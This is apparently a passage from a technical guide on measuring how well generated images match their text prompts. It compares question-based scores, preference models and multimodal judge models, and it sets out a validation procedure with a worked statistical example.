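Question-splitting methods check the details of a prompt separately. In *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a language model picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is the element itself. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question where the two models' answers differ. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

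*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSG, which splits the prompt into the smallest facts that can be true or false, writes one yes-or-no question for each, and records which questions depend on others. The table compares TIFA's unfiltered questions for "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" with the questions that DSG's rules would give.

| Element | TIFA (expected answer) | DSG | Depends on |
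|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Is this a dog? (yes) What animal is in the picture? (dog) | 1. Is there a dog? | – |
| beach | Is this a beach? (yes) What type of place is this? (beach) | 2. Is there a beach? | – |
| ocean | Is there an ocean? (yes) What type of place is this? (ocean) | 3. Is there an ocean? | – |
| wet | Is the dog wet? (yes) Is the dog wet or dry? (wet) | 4. Is the dog wet? | 1 |
| standing | Is the dog standing? (yes) What is the dog doing? (standing) | 5. Is the dog standing? | 1 |
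| next to | Is the dog next to the ocean? (yes) Is the dog next to or in the ocean? (next to) | 6. Is the dog next to the ocean? | 1, 3 |
| on | – | 7. Is the dog on the beach? | 1, 2 |

TIFA's questions include "What type of place is this?" twice, with a different expected answer each time, and none covers whether the dog is on the beach. For 30 prompts that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, only 65% of TIFA's questions were unique, compared with 98% of DSG's. Duplicates give one part of the prompt extra weight.

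The dependencies prevent contradictions, such as a model answering that there is no motorcycle and also that the motorcycle is blue. If the image shows an empty beach by the ocean, DSG skips questions 4 to 7. The evaluator has to state how skipped questions count, because the image scores 2 out of 7 (29%) if they count as failures and 2 out of 3 (67%) if they are excluded.

DSG also splits some prompts badly. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", it generated questions about whether "the someone" was happy and whether there was another person, but neither question tests who is doing what. With Qwen3.5-27B answering the questions, DSG's group score on Winoground was 44.5%, compared with 75.5% for VQAScore.

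Negation causes a more serious failure. DSG expects "yes" to every question, so for "a kitchen with no people" it may ask whether there are people and then mark a correct image down for the answer "no". On NegBench items whose correct caption stated an absence, DSG picked that caption 11% of the time and VQAScore 84%, where guessing gives 25%. Ramos and colleagues correct this by having the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone. If p and q are the two probabilities of "yes", the question scores roughly

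agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If the prompt calls for an empty kitchen and the image shows one, p and q might both be 0.05. A rule that treats "yes" as the correct answer gives 0.05, while the agreement rule gives 0.91. The full DEPICT score averages the questions and combines the result with VQAScore.

These methods are slower than VQAScore. VQAScore took 0.10 seconds per image with Qwen3.5-27B on one data-centre graphics card, while DSG took 0.38 and DEPICT 0.49. Most of the extra time is spent writing the questions, which can be reused for other images generated from the same prompt.

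Soft-TIFA, from *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), avoids errors in splitting prompts into questions by writing both from the same templates. It combines the answers' probabilities with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if one detail is wrong. Four details at 0.99 and one at 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a geometric mean of 0.54. The templates don't help with prompts that users write freely.

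### Preference models

Preference models start from an existing image-text model, CLIP for PickScore and HPS or BLIP for ImageReward, and developers fine-tune them on human judgements of generated images. PickScore learns from choices between two images for the same prompt. If the images score s_A and s_B, the model's probability that people choose A is

P(A) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Training raises the predicted probability that people prefer the image they actually chose. If one image scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 73%. Scoring takes about as much compute as with the original CLIP or BLIP.

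Preference data doesn't include the reason for each choice. If the prompt is for three cats and people pick a beautiful picture of two over a plain picture of three, training rewards the wrong count along with the beauty. The resulting score mixes alignment with the raters' taste, including the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found. Training on choices also didn't teach these models word order. On Winoground, PickScore had a group score of 6.8%, HPSv2 4.0% and ImageReward 12.8%, all below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

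*Evaluating Text to Image Synthesis* (Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these measures, treats image quality and alignment as separate. Reporting an aesthetic score beside an alignment score keeps that distinction, which is lost in a single preference score.

### Judge models in 2026

A judge model is a general multimodal model that receives the image, the text and written instructions. It can grade one image, choose between two or work through a checklist. It's the most flexible measure and usually the most expensive. Companies can change or withdraw their models, so Kamath and colleagues recommend open models that anyone can rerun later.

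The way a comparison is set up can affect the result. *Draw and Tell* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 compare two images for the same prompt, with a new session for each pair and the images randomly assigned to left and right. The judge therefore couldn't learn which system produced which image or carry over its earlier decisions.

Judges' published agreement with people varies widely between tasks. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check individual facts in images, such as whether a convex lens makes parallel rays converge. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) used checklists for images that combine several reference pictures. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell if a subject's identity had been preserved. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compared pairs of images by how strongly each showed a cultural value.

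| Task | Judge | Agreement with people | κ with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 0.82 | α = 0.77 |
| Reference checklist | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.3% | 0.64 | – |
| Reference checklist | GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 0.62 | – |
| Subject identity | – | 93.9% | 0.89 | κ = 0.93 |
| Stronger evidence of a value | Gemini | – | 0.30 | κ = 0.30 |

Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement that chance would produce, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c). For single facts, c works out to about 69%, because most facts were correct and most answers were "pass". The 94.5% agreement therefore overstates the judge's skill. The judge found 80% of the errors that people had marked. The identity result excludes images on which the two human designers disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

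Judge models can agree with one another and still differ from people, so a second judge model is no substitute for human ratings. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, two judge models agreed with each other 74% of the time, and two people agreed 54% of the time. The majority of people called the two images about the same in 30 of 60 image pairs, while the majority of judge models did so in 5.

Judges also have trouble with visual defects. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a judge's grades for how well images fitted the prompt had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, but the judge was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts. Better instructions can help. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a judge's agreement with people on 117 questions rose from 68% to 91% when it had to base its answers on evidence from the image.

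Small open models also vary in how well they agree with human labels. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), κ on 2,400 samples ranged from 0.47 for a model built for judging to 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Is the named object present? | Are the attributes right? | Does the image look good? | Is the subject preserved? | Is one model better? |
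|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP or BLIP cosine | Often | No | No | No | Weak evidence, alignment only |
| CLIP-I, DINO similarity | No | No | No | Partly, after cropping | Only on similarity to a reference |
| VQAScore | Yes | Usually | No | No | On alignment |
| TIFA, DSG | Yes | Usually, and shows which one failed | No | No | On alignment, if few prompts use negation |
| Preference model | Partly | No | Yes, by its raters' taste | No | On overall appeal |
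| Judge model | Yes | Usually | Partly, misses defects | Yes, if it receives a reference | Yes, after validation |

The entries are starting points, because a measure's rank depends on the prompts. When both measures used Qwen3.5-27B to answer, Soft-TIFA scored higher than VQAScore on the short prompts of TIFA160 (0.762 against 0.737) but clearly lower on GenAI-Bench (0.546 against 0.698).

Validation can also go out of date. GenEval, a benchmark that identifies objects with a detector and their colours with CLIP, matched human judgement when it came out in 2023. Kamath and colleagues later collected new human labels for eight generators. GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the human scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, but it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. VQAScore also agreed less well with people on generators released after the question-answering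 model it uses.

Alignment measures are not interchangeable. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine of them on the same images and found an average pairwise correlation of only 0.25 within prompts.

### A validation procedure

These steps test whether a measure works for a particular use. The evaluator should choose the candidate measures first and use different prompts for this test than for the final comparison.

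1. Sample prompts from real use, including the long, vague and unusual ones.
2. Generate several images for each prompt. To compare systems, include images from each of them. To pick the best of several candidates, use one system with different seeds.
3. Collect human ratings on separate scales for alignment and image quality. Kamath and colleagues asked about both even though they needed only alignment, because this helps raters keep the two apart. Use at least three raters per image, hide which system made it, and record how often the raters agree with one another.
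4. Compute within-prompt agreement, which is the pairwise accuracy among images for the same prompt. Leave out pairs that the raters tied, and report how many there were.
5. Resample by prompt to get an interval. Draw as many prompts as the test has, at random and with repeats, recompute the agreement, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Images for one prompt appear in several pairs, so resampling single pairs would usually make the interval too narrow.
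6. Run stress tests for the errors that matter in this use, such as the swap test for word order and attributes, or correct images of unusual subjects.
7. Report the disagreements. Sort them by cause, and count them separately for each system, as *Design Anything, Design at Scale* did to check that its judges' errors didn't favour its own system. *UniGenBench++* (2025) sorted 168 disagreements between Gemini and people, and Gemini was too strict in 95 of them and too lenient in 73.

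An invented example shows the arithmetic. An evaluator takes 40 prompts and one image for each from four systems. Four images form six pairs, so there are 240 within-prompt pairs, and the raters tied none of them. The candidate score agrees with the raters on 156 pairs, or 65%, spread over the prompts like this:

| Pairs in agreement, out of 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
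| Number of prompts | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The agreement rate has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, so the standard error of the average over 40 prompts is 0.25 / √40 ≈ 0.04. Resampling by prompt would give an interval of about 57% to 73%. Treating the 240 pairs as independent would give 59% to 71%, which is too narrow.

The whole interval lies above 50%, so the score does better than guessing. This result supports using the score to compare the systems' averages over several hundred prompts, as long as the stress tests find no error that favours one system and people check a sample. It doesn't support using the score to choose individual images, because the score would contradict the raters on about one pair in three. How much better another measure could do depends on how often the raters agree with each other. If two people agree on only 75% of pairs, there is less room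 to improve on 65% than there seems to be.

An evaluator can compare two measures by scoring the same 240 pairs with both and resampling to get an interval for the difference in agreement. If the interval includes zero, 40 prompts are too few to choose on agreement alone, and the evaluator can choose based on cost or the stress tests. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many prompts.

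The final comparison should use several images per prompt too. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimated the random error in one generator's Soft-TIFA score at 2.4 points with one image per prompt and 1.2 points with four.

### When CLIP or BLIP similarity is still sensible

Embedding similarity remains a good choice for finding coarse mismatches in very large collections. Hessel and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIPScore processed about 4,000 pairs a minute on a consumer graphics card, so a million pairs would take about 4 hours. At the speeds Ramos and colleagues measured on a far more powerful card, VQAScore would take about 27 hours and DSG more than four days. The difference grows when every text must be compared with every image, because CLIP can reuse its embeddings, while VQAScore and BLIP's matching head must process each pair separately.

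The score is therefore useful for removing web images with unrelated captions, catching code that pairs images with the wrong prompts, and flagging generated images that may have the wrong subject. The threshold should be calibrated against human judgments, as described in "Reading the number". VQAScore or a judge model can then check the details of the remaining images.

CLIP similarity is also worth reporting when the only earlier results use it, provided that the encoder and preprocessing are the same. The claim about quality should be based on a validated measure reported alongside CLIP similarity.
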